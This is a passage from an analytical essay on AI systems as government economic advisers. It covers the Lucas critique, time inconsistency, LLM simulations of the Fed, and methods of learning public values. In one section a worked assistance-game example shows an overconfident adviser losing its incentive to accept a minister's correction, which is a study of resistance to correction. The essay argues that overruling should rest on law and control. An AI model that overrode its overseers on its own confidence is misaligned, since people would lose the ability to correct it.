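Some selection is better than none, but too much is worse. Marklund and colleagues prove a similar result, which they call "Goldilocks' law". Under mild conditions, even an objective with little information can improve on a harmless baseline if the system has to stay close enough to that baseline. Developers already do something like this when they keep a language model close to its earlier version during reinforcement learning, or stop training early.

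The best fraction depends on how common and how harmful the bad policies are, which the government won't know. In this example the top 10% averages 1.0, well below the 2.7 that the best of 10,000 honest policies would have been worth. The protection also weakens with repetition, because a 1% risk at each of fifty decisions gives a 39% chance of at least one harmful choice.

Choosing economic policy at random would also be hard to defend in parliament. The adviser could instead draw five plans at random from the top tenth and let ministers make the final choice, although this would weaken the guarantee if they always picked the plan with the highest score.

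Quantilisation is only as safe as the collection of plans it starts from. If the adviser learns what is ordinary from cautious, honest officials, its choices will mostly be cautious and honest too, but it will seldom propose anything they wouldn't have thought of. If it learns from the British governments of the 1980s, changing how unemployment is counted will be one of the ordinary options and will rank near the top.

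## Predicting how people respond to policy

An adviser whose goal is safe to pursue still has to predict what each plan would do. Households and firms base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do next, so an adviser could learn from decades of data how people behaved under old policies and still be wrong about how they will behave under a new one.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that relations found in past data change when policy changes, because people adapt to the new policy. His argument, now called the Lucas critique, was about the large statistical models that economists used to compare policies. Lucas thought these models made good short-term forecasts and were likely to improve, but he did not consider this evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy. The accurate one-year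 forecasts by Mi and colleagues are therefore evidence only of forecasting skill.

Forecasters kept their models accurate by re-estimating the equations and correcting for recent errors. This works well while policy stays much the same. But they had to do it because the equations were drifting, and Lucas thought part of the drift came from people adjusting to new circumstances.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy machines, a policy governments have used to fight recessions. Suppose a machine costs $100 and the credit is 10%. As in his calculation, the firm's cost of capital is 14% a year and machines wear out at 15% a year. Using the machine for a year costs its price plus 14%, minus what the remaining 85% of the machine is worth a year later.

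| Situation | Price plus 14% | Worth a year later | Cost of a year's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit, none expected | $114.00 | $85.00 | $29.00 |
| Permanent credit | $102.60 | $76.50 | $26.10 |
| Credit this year only | $102.60 | $85.00 | $17.60 |
| No credit now, one-in-five chance of one next year | $114.00 | $83.30 | $30.70 |

Introducing a permanent credit lowers the yearly cost by $2.90. Switching on a credit that comes and goes lowers it by $13.10, about 4.5 times as much, because firms hurry to buy before it ends and had some reason to wait for it to start. The standard estimates at the time treated every tax change as permanent, so an adviser relying on them would badly underestimate how much a temporary credit would raise investment. Lucas acknowledged that the ratio would probably be somewhat smaller in a model with more realistic delays.

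He thought economists could make good estimates for a rule that firms understand, such as a tax credit that takes effect automatically in every recession, but he saw no reason to expect accurate forecasts for one-off measures. An adviser should therefore be more confident in predicting the effects of a stable rule than those of a surprise measure.

### Why aiming for more jobs can create none

An adviser could predict people's responses perfectly and still give bad advice. Kydland and Prescott had set out to show that governments could plan an economy with optimal control theory, a mathematical method for choosing the best action at each moment. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), they concluded that this method would fail even if everyone agreed on the goal and the government knew exactly what effects its policies would have, because planning is "a game against rational economic agents".

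One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. But once houses are there, the best policy is to protect them with dams. People who expect this will build, so a government that always does what is best in the current situation ends up paying for the dams.

Robert Barro and David Gordon, in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, first published in 1983, developed the same argument for inflation. In a simple version, unemployment depends on the gap between actual inflation π and expected inflation πᵉ:

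u = 5 − (π − πᵉ)

Unemployment falls below 5% only if inflation is higher than people expected, for example because workers agreed to wages that turned out to be low. The policymaker wants zero inflation and 3% unemployment, and minimises

loss = π² + (u − 3)²

Substituting the first equation into the second gives π² + (2 − π + πᵉ)². If the policymaker takes expectations as given, this is lowest when π = 1 + πᵉ/2.

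| Expected inflation | Inflation the policymaker chooses | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 4% | 2 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 1.5% | 1.75% | 4.75% | 6.1 |
| 2% | 2% | 5% | 8 |

If people expect no inflation, the policymaker chooses 1% and gets 4% unemployment. Next year people expect 1%, so the policymaker has to choose 1.5% to surprise them again, and unemployment falls by less. Inflation eventually settles at 2%, which is also what people expect. Unemployment is then back at 5% and the loss is 8. A policymaker bound to zero inflation would also have 5% unemployment, but a loss of only 4.

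The attempt to create more jobs failed because only surprise inflation lowers unemployment in this economy, and the policymaker can't keep surprising people who know its aims. Those people would expect 2% inflation from the start, without going through the adjustments in the earlier rows. The policymaker also can't stop without doing harm, because if it delivers zero inflation when people expect 2%, unemployment rises to 7% and the loss to 16.

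Kydland and Prescott stress that such a policymaker considers the whole future each time it decides, so it isn't short-sighted. An adviser that chose the best policy afresh each year would therefore still end up with a loss of 8, even if all five premises of the hopeful argument were true. The adviser also needs a way to keep its promises. Economists had largely missed this need before 1977. Fischer (1988) explains that the case for rules had looked weak until then because officials with discretion could always adopt any policy that a rule would require.

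The problem in this example comes from wanting 3% unemployment when u\* is 5%. With a target of 5%, the policymaker would choose zero inflation and have no reason to cheat. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Fed, said he never felt that temptation there. But a government that asks an AI adviser for full employment may well name a figure below u\*. To reach 3%, it needs policies that lower u\* itself, such as training or help with finding work.

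### Could an AI make more credible promises?

People sometimes keep promises because they care about their reputation. In the example, a policymaker whom people trust to deliver zero inflation can cheat once and cut this year's loss from 4 to 2. If people then expect 2% inflation for a year, next year's loss is 8 instead of 4. The added loss is twice the reduction, so cheating is worthwhile only for someone who values next year less than half as much as this one, as a minister about to leave office might.

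Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, found that reputation could enforce some rules but generally not the ideal one. The results fell between outcomes under the ideal rule and outcomes under discretion, and were closer to discretion when the policymaker cared less about the future.

An AI system could have an advantage in keeping its policy promises, because it doesn't face elections and its developers could fix its objective. If they published the system, outsiders could test whether it kept its promises in simulated recessions.

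However, an adviser can't bind the government it advises. Ministers would gain from a surprise before an election, and they could change the system's objective or ignore its advice. A law could make such changes slow and public, but it could protect a human central bank in the same way. A more capable system wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because Kydland and Prescott's argument applies even to a policymaker that works out afresh each quarter what would be best for everyone.

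In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff suggested another remedy, appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation, relative to unemployment, than the public does. The public's λ in the example is 1. If the policymaker's λ is 0.25, inflation settles at 0.5% instead of 2%, with unemployment still at 5%. The loss, measured with the public's λ, is then 4.25 instead of 8. An adviser that copied the public's values exactly would therefore serve those values worse than one that cared more about inflation. Rogoff didn't recommend a λ of zero, because such a policymaker would do nothing to soften a recession.

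### Knowledge that nobody has collected

An adviser also needs information about the people whose behaviour it predicts. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that much of this information never reaches a planner because it is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by filling ships that would otherwise sail half empty. Statistics omit such details because they add together things that differ in location and quality. Hayek thought prices let people use this knowledge without anyone having to collect it in one place. If a mine closes and tin becomes scarce, the price of tin rises and users economise, whether or not they know why.

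Some knowledge appears only when people act. A café owner may not know whether she would hire a second cook until a good one applies, and the cook may not know what wage he would accept until he hears an offer. Hayek developed this point in a 1968 lecture on competition as a way of discovering facts.

The usual reply, that data and computing have changed the situation, is a good answer to the part of Hayek's argument about collecting information. Payroll companies process millions of wages every month, job sites record which advertisements people open, and large retailers plan the movement of huge numbers of products. An LLM could even interview the café owner. The reply is much less convincing about knowledge that appears only through action. Records show what people chose at past wages and taxes, while the adviser needs to know what they would choose at others. Asking them may not help,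 since a firm that hopes for a hiring subsidy has a reason to say it can't hire without one.

How much this matters depends on the adviser's task. If it recommends an interest rate, a café owner still decides whether to hire a cook. If it ran a national job guarantee, it would need information about what work needed doing in every town, and would probably do better to let each town choose its own projects.

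### Rules that learn from past data

Some of the most impressive results for AI policymakers depend on the assumption that Lucas criticised. In *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021) used US data from 1987 to 2007 to estimate how inflation and output respond to interest rates. They then trained a simulated central bank in the estimated economy, much as Wang later did. The bank was trained to minimise a loss that gave equal weight to the squared deviation of inflation from 2% and the squared output gap (the gap between output and its potential), with an extra penalty for large misses.

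The learned rules did better than common rules and the Fed's actual interest rates in a replay of the same period. When Hinterlang and Tänzer used a neural network to represent the economy, linear rules cut the loss by over 35% and nonlinear ones by over 43%.

These figures assume that the economy's equations stay the same whichever rule the bank follows. Hinterlang and Tänzer acknowledge that the results could change if people had rational expectations, as Lucas argued. They suggest the effect may be limited, because the bank's goal stays the same and people may adapt slowly. But Barro and Gordon's problem shows how misleading the assumption can be. A system trained while expected inflation stayed at zero would learn to choose 1% inflation and appear to cut the loss from 4 to 2, but the loss would be 8 once people adapted.

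Hinterlang and Tänzer also tried their linear rules in 11 other economic models, in which people usually look ahead. The rules generally kept the economy more stable than common alternatives did. This is reassuring about the linear rules, but the 43% figure comes from the nonlinear ones. The replay also covered the same years as the estimates, and those years exclude the financial crisis.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Monetary Model* instead simulates a household that learns while the central bank and the government follow fixed rules. The household knows its own preferences but not how the economy works, so it learns by trial and error how much to spend, work and hold as money. Inflation can settle at the central bank's target or at a much lower rate. In earlier models of learning, households could reach each outcome only under certain combinations of monetary and fiscal policy. This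 household could learn all of the outcomes, so the economy might end up in more states than economists had thought. However, the household learned slowly and didn't always stay at an outcome once it had found one.

Economists have often responded to Lucas by assuming that people understand a new policy immediately. If real households learn more like the simulated one, that assumption will also give wrong predictions, particularly for the first few years, on which voters are most likely to judge a government.

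### A simulated Fed committee

Other researchers have used AI to predict what policymakers themselves will do. In *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) simulated the Fed's rate-setting committee with twelve copies of an LLM. Each played a real member, with a biography and known policy views, and used the economic data available at the time to recommend an interest rate. The simulated members then discussed the economy, the chair proposed a rate, and they voted.

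Kazinnik and Sinclair tested the committee on 218 meetings between February 2000 and June 2026. The committee started each meeting from the actual interest rate, so errors couldn't build up from one meeting to the next.

| Forecast | Mean error, in basis points | Right direction | Mean error when the Fed moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 8.3 | 91% | 12.8 |
| Same members' opinions, combined by a formula | 7.5 | 93% | 13.6 |
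| No change | 12.6 | 66% | 37.0 |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 28% | 35.0 |

The formula was about as accurate as the discussion, so most of that accuracy came from the members' initial opinions. Discussion mainly made the members agree more.

The LLM might have remembered the decisions from its training data. Jahangir Alam and colleagues found this problem with inflation forecasts in 2026, according to Kazinnik and Sinclair. ChatGPT looked competitive when it "forecast" past inflation but was inaccurate about future inflation. The LLM in the Fed simulation could also recall 97% of the rate decisions when asked directly, but there is good evidence that it wasn't just copying them. The simulated committee's mean error was 8.2 basis points for meetings before the end of the LLM's training data and 9.1 for meetings after it. Nine of the committee's ten largest errors were at meetings whose outcome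 the LLM could recall.

The evidence of forecasting skill is weaker. From September 2023 to June 2026, the Fed met 23 times and cut rates six times, by 1.75 percentage points in total. The simulated committee predicted the right direction 18 times, with a mean error of 8.7 basis points. Predicting no change every time would have been right 17 times, with a mean error of 7.6. At the earlier meetings, the committee had clearly beaten a no-change forecast, with a mean error of about 8.3 basis points against 13.2. There are too few recent meetings to conclude that memory helped it at the earlier ones, but its similar error before and after the cutoff doesn't rule that out.

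Kazinnik and Sinclair also recorded forecasts in April 2026 for later meetings. The forecasts implied a rate cut in April and a rise in June, but the Fed left rates unchanged both times. A corrected version of the program classified both decisions correctly, but only in hindsight.

The test treats whatever the Fed did as the right answer, so even perfect accuracy wouldn't show that the simulated committee gave good advice. In January 2022, US consumer prices had risen about 7% over a year and the Fed kept its interest rate near zero. The simulated committee chose a rate about 0.3 percentage points higher, and the test counted this as one of its 12 largest errors. Many economists now think the Fed should have started raising rates earlier. To judge which decision was better, someone would have to estimate what inflation and unemployment would have been under the simulated committee's rate,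 and the Lucas critique applies to that estimate too.

The simulation may be more useful for showing how LLMs respond to political pressure. Kazinnik and Sinclair had a president demand a rate cut of one percentage point at the July 2026 meeting. When the pressure affected only the chair's proposal, the other members voted it down and the outcome hardly changed. When all the members heard the demand, the final rate fell by about 0.1 points, although the demand contained no economic information. A public demand for a one-point rise raised the rate by about 0.1 points.

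Kazinnik and Sinclair conclude that voting rules can stop a captured chair but can't stop public persuasion. The first result depends on a rule in the simulation that replaces a rejected proposal with the committee's median preference. Neither result is strong evidence about real officials, who might give in to public pressure more or less than the models do. But the models moved a tenth of the way towards a loud demand, so if a government used an LLM as an adviser, someone who could get such demands into the news the LLM reads might influence its advice.

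The choice of members had a larger effect. In a scenario with rising unemployment and persistent inflation, Kazinnik and Sinclair created two versions of the twelve-member committee by replacing four members with officials known for prioritising either inflation or jobs. By the end of the year, the two committees' interest rates differed by 1.68 percentage points. In a replay of 2021–22, telling the committee to care only about inflation raised rates by 0.06 points per meeting. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the first effect built up over four meetings. Still, a government that writes an objective for an LLM adviser should check whether the description of the adviser's character has more influence on its advice.

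### Simulated workers and consumers

An adviser could also use LLMs to simulate the people a policy affects. The LLM Economist, a 2025 project by Seth Karten and colleagues, uses language models as both the workers and the planner that sets their taxes. The workers' incomes and backgrounds are based on US census data. In simulations with up to 100 workers, the planner found taxes that gave higher welfare than the Saez formula did.

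Simulating workers with LLMs partly answers the Lucas critique, because a simulated worker can read about a tax that no country has tried and respond to it. But LLMs have learned about work and taxes from existing text, including economics textbooks, so the simulated workers might respond as a textbook predicts even if real workers wouldn't.

Comparisons with real people have given mixed results. In 2025 Nikoleta Anesti, Edward Hill and Andreas Joseph tested an LLM whose training data ended before the British inflation surge of 2022. They gave it information about prices and compared its answers with those in a household survey. The model tracked people's average answers fairly well over short periods and, like them, was especially sensitive to food prices. This is useful because expected inflation determines the outcome in Barro and Gordon's problem.

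LLMs have been less successful at imitating particular people. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of real Americans from their answers to about 500 questions, then compared each twin with the person in 19 further studies. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers was about 0.2 on average, and the twins' answers varied less.

A government mostly needs to predict averages, but too little variety among simulated people can distort these as well. Suppose the lowest wages that unemployed people would accept are spread evenly between £10 and £20 an hour. If the wage on offer rises from £14 to £16, another fifth of them will take a job. But if the simulated people's lowest acceptable wages all lie between £14 and £16, the same rise will lead all of them to take one. An adviser that relied on the simulation would expect five times as many new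 workers as it got.

### How large a step to take

Since these predictions are uncertain, an adviser may have to recommend a smaller step than its best forecast suggests. The economist William Brainard showed this in 1967. Suppose unemployment is two percentage points too high, and each extra 1% of GDP in public spending lowers it by one point on average. The effect is uncertain, with a standard deviation of σ. If the government spends an extra x% of GDP, the expected squared miss is:

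(2 − x)² + σ²x²

The first term is the loss from doing too little on average. The second is the risk from the policy's uncertain effect, and this risk grows with the size of the policy. The sum is lowest when x = 2/(1 + σ²).

| Uncertainty (σ) | Best extra spending | Expected squared miss | Expected squared miss if x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% of GDP | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 1% | 2 | 4 |

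Doing nothing also gives a squared miss of 4, so when σ is 1, trying to close the whole gap is no better on average than leaving unemployment alone. Uncertainty about something else, such as oil prices, doesn't change the best step, because it adds the same risk whatever the government spends.

Brainard's result is particularly relevant to an adviser that proposes untried policies, because their effects are usually the most uncertain. It also supports combining policies. If σ is 0.5 and the government has two equally effective measures with independent errors, it should spend about 0.9% of GDP on each. This reduces the expected squared miss from 0.8 with one measure to 0.44 with both. An AI might be good at finding such combinations, but it would have to show that the errors were independent.

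Caution sometimes calls for a large step. Ulf Söderström showed in 2002 that a central bank may need to respond more strongly when it is unsure how persistent inflation is. Similarly, a small cut in fishing quotas could be riskier than a large one if the fish stock is close to collapse.

### What a fair trial would look like

A government could test an adviser's forecasts before acting on its advice. Kazinnik and Sinclair have a good method for this. For Fed meetings from July 2026 onwards, they planned to file each forecast five to seven days in advance, with the odds from two prediction markets. The date stamp prevents later changes, and the LLM can't have read the result. An economic adviser could do the same for unemployment and inflation. Its forecasts should have to beat both the officials' own and a simple assumption of no change.

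A trial in one country would be slow. Suppose the adviser's forecast is more accurate than the officials' forecast 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from luck at the usual 5% significance level, the government would need about 190 independent comparisons. At eight a year, that would take about 24 years. Testing the adviser in many countries at once would be faster, but doubling the number of countries would not halve the time, because a single oil shock can upset the forecasts for all of them.

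The trial should also test predictions about the effects of policies. The government could offer a new hiring subsidy in randomly chosen towns and ask the adviser to predict, before it starts, how much employment will differ between those towns and the rest. Some of the subsidies tested should be unlike anything in the adviser's training data. Predicting the results of ten such experiments well would be better evidence than matching 218 Fed decisions. This method can't test predictions about national interest rates, because a country can't set a different rate for some of its towns.

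Officials should decide in advance which results would count as success, and include measures of hardship that aren't part of the adviser's objective. They could also add a politician's demand to the adviser's reading material and check whether its recommendation changes.

Trial results might not hold once the government starts following the adviser's recommendations. During a trial, firms and workers have no reason to react to recommendations that nobody acts on. If firms later expect the government to act on them, they may delay hiring until the next subsidy or raise prices before the next stimulus. A government could start with one small, reversible policy and keep checking the adviser's predictions as people learn what to expect.

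## Learning what people value

The last premise of the hopeful argument is that an adviser can learn from the public how much weight to give each goal. Economists and AI researchers have tried to infer people's values from what they buy, how they vote and what they can agree on after a discussion.

### What people buy

A purchase shows that someone wanted a product more than the money it cost. In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, McAllester (2026) would use this evidence to run a whole economy. He imagines machines doing all the work, including management, with the objective of maximising consumption, with each product weighted by its market price. He likens this to a democracy in which people vote by shopping.

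This sounds like central planning, but the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich found in 1939 that an ideal plan has much in common with a competitive market. Suppose a tonne of steel can make either one $20,000 car or 50 bicycles at $500 each, and ignore all other costs. The bicycles are worth $25,000, so a planner would move steel from cars to bicycles. Bicycles would then get cheaper and cars more expensive, until a tonne of steel made the same value of either, say $22,000. That $22,000 is the shadow price of steel, which consumers never buy directly. If factories have to pay this price, car and bicycle factories break even, and a factory that turned a tonne of steel into $18,000 worth of shelves would lose money.

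In McAllester's version of the theorem, no small change can improve a plan if and only if there are shadow prices like this at which every working factory breaks even and no idle one could make a profit. The machines could therefore be agents competing for profit, with no central planner. But the theorem describes only the end point in a simple model, not how to reach it, and a much better plan that requires large changes could still exist.

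The main weakness is that purchases give more weight to the preferences of people with more money. Suppose a pharmacy has one packet of a painkiller left. Someone with $100 would pay $20 for it, and someone with $5,000 would pay $200. The richer person gets it, although the poorer one offered a fifth of their money and the richer one only a twenty-fifth. McAllester accepts this objection. He thinks prices would reflect people's values better if everyone had the same basic income, then sets fairness aside for the rest of the paper.

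Equal incomes would not help a government that wants full employment, because nobody in McAllester's economy has a job. His objective leaves out whatever people get from work besides pay. In today's economy, we can infer some of that value from the wages people accept. If someone turns down an unpleasant job at $20 an hour and takes a pleasant one at $18, the more pleasant work is worth at least $2 an hour to them. But unemployed people can't make that choice, and nobody can buy a lower unemployment rate for their town.

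### What people vote for

Voting gives everyone equal weight and can cover things that are not for sale. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system to design an economic policy that people would vote for.

Their policy was a rule for sharing money in a game with four players. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts of between 2 and 10. The players chose how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before the rule divided it among them. For example, suppose the rich player contributes 5 of 10 coins and three poorer players each contribute both of their 2. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and three traditional rules would divide it as follows:

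| Rule | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each way of dividing the coins has a drawback. With equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin they contribute, so people learn to contribute less and live off the others. Paying players by the number of coins they contribute solves that problem but leaves the rich player far ahead. Paying them by the fraction of their coins they contribute helps poorer players more, but here the rich player gets back only 2.5 of the 5 coins they put in, so they have good reason to stop contributing.

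Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate people playing the game, and added a formula for how they voted. The AI then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. New groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use in a last set of rounds for more money.

| Rival | Vote for the AI's rule |
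|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| In proportion to fraction contributed | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on perfectly rational simulated players | 57.2% |
| Human referees, trained and paid by the vote | 62.4% |

The AI's rule mostly paid people according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. It did less well when the players started out very unequal. When one player started with 10 coins and the other three with 2 each, it won 47.4% of the vote against a rule that paid by fraction alone, which is too close to half to count as a defeat.

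These votes are good evidence about the game, because people had tried both rules and had money at stake. But a government can't let voters live under two tax systems before they choose. The best predictor of a player's vote was how much they had received relative to their endowment, and the simulated players voted on that alone. The AI had learned what made people better off in the game, but perhaps little about what they thought was fair.

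A system that maximises votes may also sacrifice a minority, as Koster and colleagues acknowledge. In the game, the minority was one rich player, who could respond by contributing less. The rule trained on rational players paid out mainly to the three poorer players, but it still lost the vote because the rich player stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. Unemployed people have no such power. If 4% of the labour force is out of work, a plan that ends their benefits to pay for a tax cut could win the votes of the other 96%. Koster and colleagues suggest building protections for minorities into the objective, much as laws do. They also reject "AI government" and want elected people to decide which policies to carry out.

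In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) review later work in which the AI started from a random rule. After about seven cycles in which people played, voted and provided new training data, its rule was more popular than strong human designs. But Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people who know their behaviour is training the system may try to influence it. For example, a firm that wanted lower taxes could cut investment during training and recover the cost later.

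### What people agree on after a discussion

A vote records opinions that people may hold for poor reasons or would change after hearing from others. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People in groups of about five wrote their opinions privately. One language model drafted group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, to choose which drafts to show the group. The participants then ranked those drafts themselves and criticised the winner, and the system wrote a new set.

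People preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants with some training and a bonus for success, so professionals might have done better. After discussion through the AI, the majority's lead over the minority in a group grew by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read each other's opinions did not move closer to agreement.

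The system did this while taking dissenters into account. On average, 29% of a divided group held the minority view, and the first statements gave that view a weight of 29%. After the criticisms, its weight rose to 36%.

Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support rose from 77% to 85% for a higher minimum wage and from 75% to 80% for reaching net zero emissions, though the statistical evidence for both shifts was fairly weak. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. The participants heard no experts, and the system didn't check facts. A group that wrongly believed a higher minimum wage could never cause job losses might therefore have agreed on a statement containing that error.

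An adviser also needs to know how much of one thing people would give up for another. 85% support for a higher minimum wage doesn't show that, and nobody in these experiments had to make that kind of trade-off. It would be better to ask an assembly to choose between two plans, with forecasts of jobs and prices for each.

Agreement may also be the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus can conflict with deliberation, even as Habermas understood it. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group can endorse a statement that sets out its disagreements fairly. Alternatively, the system in *Generative Social Choice* (2025) produces several statements, each with its own supporters. If 60% of people put low inflation first and 40% put jobs first, three of five statements would come from the larger group and two from the smaller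 one. An adviser could work out a plan for each, which is more honest than a compromise that nobody proposed.

The experiments used small groups, but a country has millions of people. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, suggest combining the views of small groups in stages. A thousand people would form 100 tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The system would then look for common ground among ten tables at a time, and people could check the result at every stage. But a view held by one person at each table could be left out of every table's statement, even though 100 people held it.

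Current methods do carry that risk. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarising the opinions of 3,000 Americans and found that the summaries systematically under-represented minority views. Ordinary language models would be of limited help in checking the summaries, because their ratings had a correlation of less than 0.4 with people's ratings.

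People also have limited time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators save effort for the organisers but not for participants, who still have to read, write and come back. It explores giving each person an AI representative to deliberate for them. That would remove the limit on how many people can take part, but only if the representative can predict what the person would say. The digital twins in the last section were poor at predicting individuals' answers, which suggests that this is still a long way off.

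### An adviser that knows it is unsure

Purchases, votes and discussions all leave room for error about what people want. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan proposed building that uncertainty into the system. In their model, now called an assistance game, a person and a machine share one objective, but only the person knows what it is. The machine has to infer it from what the person says and does. Russell built his book *Human Compatible* (2019) around this idea, because asking questions and accepting correction help such a machine meet its objective.

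Suppose an adviser doesn't know whether unemployed people mainly want jobs or an income. It can recommend a job guarantee, recommend cash payments, or ask people first, which loses one point because of the delay.

| | People want jobs | People want income |
|---|---|---|
| Job guarantee | 10 | 2 |
| Cash payments | 2 | 10 |
| Ask, then follow the answer | 9 | 9 |

If p is the probability that people want jobs, the guarantee is worth 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p on average. When p is 50%, either policy is worth 6 and asking is worth 9, so the adviser asks. When p is above 87.5%, the guarantee is worth more than 9 and the adviser goes ahead without asking.

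The same reasoning applies to correction. Suppose the adviser is 80% sure that people want jobs and has started the guarantee when a minister orders it to switch to cash. The adviser believes that ministers cancel 90% of the guarantees people don't want and, by mistake, 10% of those they do. By Bayes' rule, the order lowers its estimate that people want jobs to:

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 31%

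The adviser now expects cash to be better, so it has a reason of its own to obey. If it had initially been 99% sure, its estimate would have fallen only to 92%, and it would have concluded that the minister was wrong. In this example, the adviser has no reason of its own to accept correction if its initial confidence is above 90%.

That is harmless if the confidence is justified. At 95% the guarantee is worth 9.6 on average, which is better than asking. But if the adviser is right only 70% of the time when it claims to be 95% sure, the guarantee is worth 7.6, and the adviser should have asked. More evidence may not fix this. Perhaps unemployed people most want respect, as the Germans who became happier on retiring might suggest. An adviser that has considered only jobs and income will treat every observation as evidence for one of them, and can become almost certain of a wrong answer. Ryan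 Carey showed in 2018 that such errors in a system's assumptions can remove its incentive to let people switch it off.

Designers can reduce the danger by giving the adviser a wide range of possible goals and never letting it rule any out completely. Tessler and colleagues suggest a modest version for AI mediators, in which the system asks participants for more information when it is unsure of their preferences and lets them see and correct its predictions. These measures are sensible, but a government can't easily check whether an adviser's confidence is justified. The government's power to overrule the adviser should therefore depend on law and control of the system, not on whether the adviser still has doubts.

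### When people want different things

The simplest assistance game has one person in it. An adviser to a government has to serve millions, and they can disagree in ways that no amount of listening will resolve. Suppose three voters rank three priorities for next year's budget:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Jobs | Stable prices | Environment |
| Ben | Stable prices | Environment | Jobs |
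| Cara | Environment | Jobs | Stable prices |

Ana and Cara prefer jobs to stable prices. Ana and Ben prefer stable prices to the environment. Ben and Cara prefer the environment to jobs. Each voter is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in 1785. Whoever sets the order of voting can then decide the result. If the voters first choose between jobs and prices, and the winner faces the environment, the environment wins. If they start with prices against the environment, jobs win.

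In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. With three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings into a complete and consistent ranking for society can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
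- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

A practical adviser has to give up at least one of the conditions for combining people's preferences. It shouldn't reject a plan that everyone prefers or let one person dictate the result. It could drop the requirement to handle any set of preferences if people's views were simple enough. Majority voting produces no cycles when everyone places the options along the same line, such as from low to high public spending, and prefers those closer to their own favourite. But jobs, prices and the environment don't fit on one line, so majority voting could still produce cycles.

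The third condition, independence, is usually the best one to relax. Suppose three voters rank jobs first, prices second and the environment third, while two rank prices first, the environment second and jobs third. The Borda count, a common voting method, gives two points for a first place and one for a second. Prices then win with 7 points, against 6 for jobs and 2 for the environment. If the environment is removed, jobs beat prices by three votes to two. An option with no chance of winning can therefore change the result, which gives an adviser another way to influence a choice through the options it offers.

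The Borda count also rewards lying. Suppose the two voters really preferred jobs to the environment. Honest rankings would then have given jobs 8 points and the win, but by ranking jobs last, they got prices instead. Tacchetti and colleagues note that any ranked voting system either leaves some room for strategic voting or has other serious defects.

This matters for AI systems because many of them already combine people's rankings implicitly. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that the standard way of training a language model on human preferences can amount to a Borda count when people disagree. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should instead choose their methods deliberately, using social choice theory. One property they consider is independence of clones, which means that adding near-copies of an option doesn't change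 the outcome. This is useful because an AI adviser can quickly draft many versions of the same plan.

The Habermas Machine uses a voting rule with this property, the Schulze method. It also violates Arrow's independence condition, but less often in practice. If one option beats every other in a head-to-head vote, it wins, and removing a losing option can't change that. In the five-voter example, jobs would win with or without the environment on the list.

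One could also ask how strongly people feel. Two voters' mild preference might then count for less than the third's desperate need, and Arrow's theorem, which covers only rankings, would no longer apply. An earlier version of the Habermas Machine combined strengths of preference with social welfare functions. Tessler and colleagues object that this approach assumes one person's strength of feeling is comparable with another's and encourages people to exaggerate.

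Korinek and Balwit instead accept an incomplete ranking. Even a divided society agrees on many comparisons, such as that saving lives is better than not saving them. Their socially aligned system never contradicts a ranking that everyone or nearly everyone accepts. Where there is no such agreement, the system has no instruction, and society has to settle the matter through politics or leave people free to choose. Rights work the same way, protecting a few things that nearly everyone accepts and leaving the rest open.

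Two thirds of the voters supported each step in the budget cycle, so a two-thirds rule would not have prevented it. Ruling out cycles requires a majority of more than two thirds when there are three options, and more than 95% when there are 20. An adviser held to that standard would have no advice on most budgets, but it could still rule out plans that almost everyone thinks are worse than some other plan, then give the rest to ministers.

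### Serving the government or serving society

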